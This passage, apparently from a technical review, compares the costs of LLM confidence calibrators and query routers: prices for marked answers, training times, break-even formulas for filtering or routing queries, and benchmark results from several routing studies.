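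A developer with no suitable training data can also ask the target model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Most models' estimates ranked the tasks better than chance, but every model overestimated how many it would solve.

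## What each kind of calibrator costs

The calibrators compared so far often differ by only a few points of AUROC, so a developer may choose between them on cost. The developer pays to have answers marked correct or incorrect, to train the calibrator, to run it on each query, and to repeat some of this work when the target model changes.

### Marked answers

A marked answer costs the same whichever kind of calibrator learns from it. The developer pays to run the target model and then to mark what it wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, give detailed prices in a study of routers. They ran 13 large models on 12,446 prompts and paid $2,772, including about $500 for language models to judge some of the answers. That comes to 1.7 cents per marked answer. Running GPT-5 cost 3.3 cents per prompt, and running Qwen3-235B, a cheaper open model, cost 0.18 cents. (The paper's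 captions give these costs in dollars per million tokens, but they add up to the total bill, so they must be plain dollars.)

At GPT-5's price, not counting marking, the 500 answers that Ye and Durrett used for each forest would cost about $17, and the 10,000 that Xiao and colleagues used for each model-specific text calibrator would cost about $330. The text calibrators of Kapoor and colleagues were already useful with 1,000 answers, which would cost about $33. So for short questions, the price of labels is rarely a strong reason to prefer a forest.

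The price matters more for AI agents. GPT-5 cost 22 cents per task on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, compared with 1.2 cents per question on MMLU-Pro.

### Training

Zhou and colleagues trained all three of their calibrators on the same marked answers, so their training times are directly comparable.

| Calibrator | Hardware | Training time per target model |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with demand ratings | Laptop processor | 4 seconds |
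| Forest with word embeddings | Laptop processor | 160 seconds |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text | One V100 graphics card | 300 hours |

For all 15 target models, the ratings forests took one minute and the text calibrators took 4,500 hours, which is 270,000 times as long. The paper puts the gap at around six orders of magnitude, which would be a million times.

A developer today could probably train the text calibrator much faster, because the V100 dates from 2017. The 4 seconds covers ten rounds of training, each on nine-tenths of the questions. If the 300 hours also covers ten rounds, training one text calibrator for actual use would take about 30 hours.

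The 4 seconds leaves out the cost of the ratings. GPT-4o wrote a separate reply of up to 1,000 tokens for each of the 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues give no price for this. If every reply had used the full 1,000 tokens, the output would have cost about $2,900 at GPT-5's price in *LLMRouterBench* ($10 per million tokens), or $255 at DeepSeek-V3's ($0.88). Most replies were probably shorter, but the developer also pays for the input. DeepSeek-V3 may be good enough, since the forest did almost as well with its ratings as with GPT-4o's.

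### When the target model changes

A new target model makes different mistakes, so either kind of calibrator normally needs new marked answers. At the average price above, running GPT-5 on all 16,108 of Zhou and colleagues' questions would cost about $540. Their subset of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same estimates of each model's abilities and would cost about $210.

After that, because the ratings describe the questions and not the target model, the developer can reuse them and retrain the forest in seconds. A text calibrator needs another long training run, unless the developer uses one calibrator for many models, as Xiao and colleagues did. A forest that uses output probabilities is also quick to retrain, but it can't be used if the new model's provider doesn't release them.

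Even changing the confidence threshold can require retraining. Garg and Moschitti had to train their threshold-predicting filter separately for each of five thresholds, while their score-predicting filter works with any threshold.

### Running the calibrator before the target model

A random forest that uses output probabilities takes almost no compute, but, like an answer-aware calibrator, it can't run until the target model has run. Both can keep a wrong answer from reaching the user, but neither saves the compute used to generate it. Features from explanations take far more compute because they require hundreds or thousands of extra runs per question. Only a question-only calibrator can avoid running the target model.

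Suppose the calibrator costs c per query, the target model costs C, and the calibrator passes on a share p of the queries. The average cost per query is C without the calibrator and c + pC with it. Filtering therefore saves money when c + pC < C, or

c < (1 − p)C.

Running 10,000 queries through a target model that costs 3.3 cents per query would cost $330. A filter that costs 0.1 cents per query and stops 20% of the queries would add $10 but reduce the target model's cost to $264, saving $56 overall. The filter would break even if it stopped about 3% of the queries.

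Filtering queries with demand ratings is expensive. Eighteen ratings of up to 1,000 tokens each could cost 1.6 cents per query at DeepSeek-V3's output price, so the filter would have to stop 48% of queries to break even. At $10 per million tokens, the ratings could cost 18 cents, several times the price of the answer, so filtering could never save money. Using only the six most important ratings would cut the cost by about two-thirds.

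The rule also excludes a text calibrator as large as its target model. In the 2022 test by Varshney and colleagues, the calibrator and the target were both BERT-base and read the same input, so c would be about equal to C. The calibrator could not save money even if it predicted errors perfectly.

Garg and Moschitti's filter used much less compute relative to its answering model. For each question in ASNQ, the answering model had to score about 400 candidate sentences, while the filter read only the short question. They set the filter to stop 20% of the questions, and total running time fell from 531 to 433 seconds, a saving of 18.5%. The saving was 1.5 points short of 20% because running the filter and moving data also took time. The timing didn't include document search, which the filter would also avoid for the questions it stopped.

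### Counting the lost answers

The break-even rule ignores the right answers that users no longer get. Suppose the target model in the example would have answered 40% of the 2,000 stopped queries correctly. Users lose 800 right answers and the developer saves $56, or 7 cents per lost answer. If ℓ is the share of all queries that lose a right answer and v is the value of one, filtering is worthwhile when

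(1 − p)C > c + ℓv.

In the example, v must be below 7 cents. The filter also stops 1,200 wrong answers, and in a field such as medicine, avoiding them could be worth far more than the computing cost.

Garg and Moschitti report a headline saving of about 60% with little loss of recall, but the number of runs avoided per right answer lost varies. On the Alexa questions, a larger version of the threshold-predicting filter stopped 45.8% of questions and lost 4.9 points at a score threshold of 0.5. For every 10,000 questions, that is 4,580 runs avoided and 490 right answers lost, or about nine runs per lost answer. The smaller filter avoided almost as many runs, so making the filter larger helped only slightly. On SQuAD, with the smaller models and the same threshold, the filter avoided only about four runs per lost answer.

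### Sending queries to a cheaper model

A router sends the stopped queries to a cheaper model instead of declining them, so it loses fewer right answers. If the cheaper model costs K per query, a question-only router saves money when c < (1 − p)(C − K), where c is the calibrator's cost per query, C is the main model's cost per query, and p is the share of queries still sent to the main model.

An answer-aware calibrator can also save money. The system runs the cheap model on every query and calls the expensive one only if the calibrator doubts the cheap model's answer. This saves money when K + c < (1 − p)C, meaning that the calibrator and the cheap model together cost less than the expensive calls they avoid. With Qwen3-235B at 0.18 cents per query, GPT-5 at 3.3 cents and the calibrator at 0.1 cents, the system has to keep at least 8.5% of the cheap model's answers to break even.

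Li and colleagues tested both arrangements in *LLMRouterBench*, along with simpler routers. In the table, HybridLLM, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM choose between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. The clustering router divides past queries into 64 groups by their embeddings and sends each new query to the model with the best record in its group, accounting for price. It needs no neural-network training and can choose from all 13 models. Accuracy is the average over ten datasets, and cost is the total for the test queries, apparently excluding the cost of running the routers.

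| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| HybridLLM (fine-tuned transformer, reads the question) | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT (cheap model first, then a fine-tuned scorer) | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| Clustering router | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| RouteLLM (small model on fixed embeddings) | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 |

A useful baseline is choosing between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 at random. Sending 44% of queries to GPT-5 this way would cost the same as FrugalGPT and give an accuracy of 60.2%, slightly better than FrugalGPT's. HybridLLM beats a random mix of the same cost by 0.8 points, RouteLLM does so by 2.9 and the clustering router by 3.5. The fine-tuned routers might do better with other thresholds, and the clustering router had more models to choose from. The clustering router's setting in the table is also one that matched GPT-5 on the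 test data, which makes its result look slightly better than it should.

RouteLLM seems to have learned mainly which kinds of question suit which model. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of GPT-5's on eight of the ten datasets. It was more accurate than GPT-5 on the other two, SimpleQA and a set of open-ended requests, where Qwen3-235B also beat GPT-5.

Li and colleagues also compared routers on accuracy alone, using 20 models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The clustering router reached 71.9%, the same as Model-SAT, which has 14 billion trained weights. RouterDC, with 7 billion, reached 61.3%, below the best single model's 68.0%. The clustering router still takes compute to run, because its embeddings came from a model with 7 billion weights, but replacing that model with one of 23 million weights lowered the router's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

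### Nearest neighbours and fine-tuned transformers

A nearest-neighbour router finds the past queries whose embeddings are closest to the new query's and chooses the model that did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using fixed embeddings. Nearest neighbours averaged 76.95% accuracy and the best method 77.01%. The methods were also close on one benchmark when scored on accuracy and cost together. Averaged over four cost weightings, nearest neighbours scored 26.34 and the best method 26.45.

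Lu and colleagues fine-tuned eight routers end to end, in case fixed embeddings had held back the more complex methods. They used a transformer with about 340 million weights and trained on 302,000 questions, with marked answers from nine models. The eight routers averaged 69.38%, the same as nearest neighbours using the same data and the transformer without fine-tuning. A perfect router would have reached 82.65%. The experiment required 2.8 million marked answers, which would cost about $5,000 even at Qwen3-235B's price.

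Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. Before fine-tuning, questions that at most three of the nine models could answer made up 14% of this benchmark but accounted for 65% of the gap to a perfect router. They suggest giving routers evidence from the models' attempts, such as the beginning of an answer, which would mean paying for part of a run.

These results count against paying for fine-tuning, but they are only indirect evidence about calibrators, because a router compares models on the same question while a calibrator compares questions for the same model. A predictor that gave the exact difficulty of each question, but no information about which model could answer it, would work well as a calibrator but be useless for routing. Nearest-neighbour methods also use embeddings from a transformer, so their results don't show how well a forest that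 uses output probabilities would perform.

Nearest neighbours can also run quickly. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) timed several methods on all the queries in one benchmark. Nearest neighbours took 66 seconds on an ordinary processor, while routers based on graph networks and attention took 866 to 906 seconds on an A100 graphics card. The slower methods were no more accurate. Nearest neighbours averaged 52.7 over ten tests on a score that combines accuracy and cost, where higher is better. A linear model averaged 53.1, the best graph router 51.8 and the best attention router 50.2. All the methods used fixed BERT embeddings, so the test doesn't cover fine-tuned text calibrators.

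Li also trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others. The nearest-neighbour router lost 2.6 points, the linear model 3.3 and the attention routers 4.5 to 4.9. But a nearest-neighbour router has to store its past queries, so its memory use grows with the training data.
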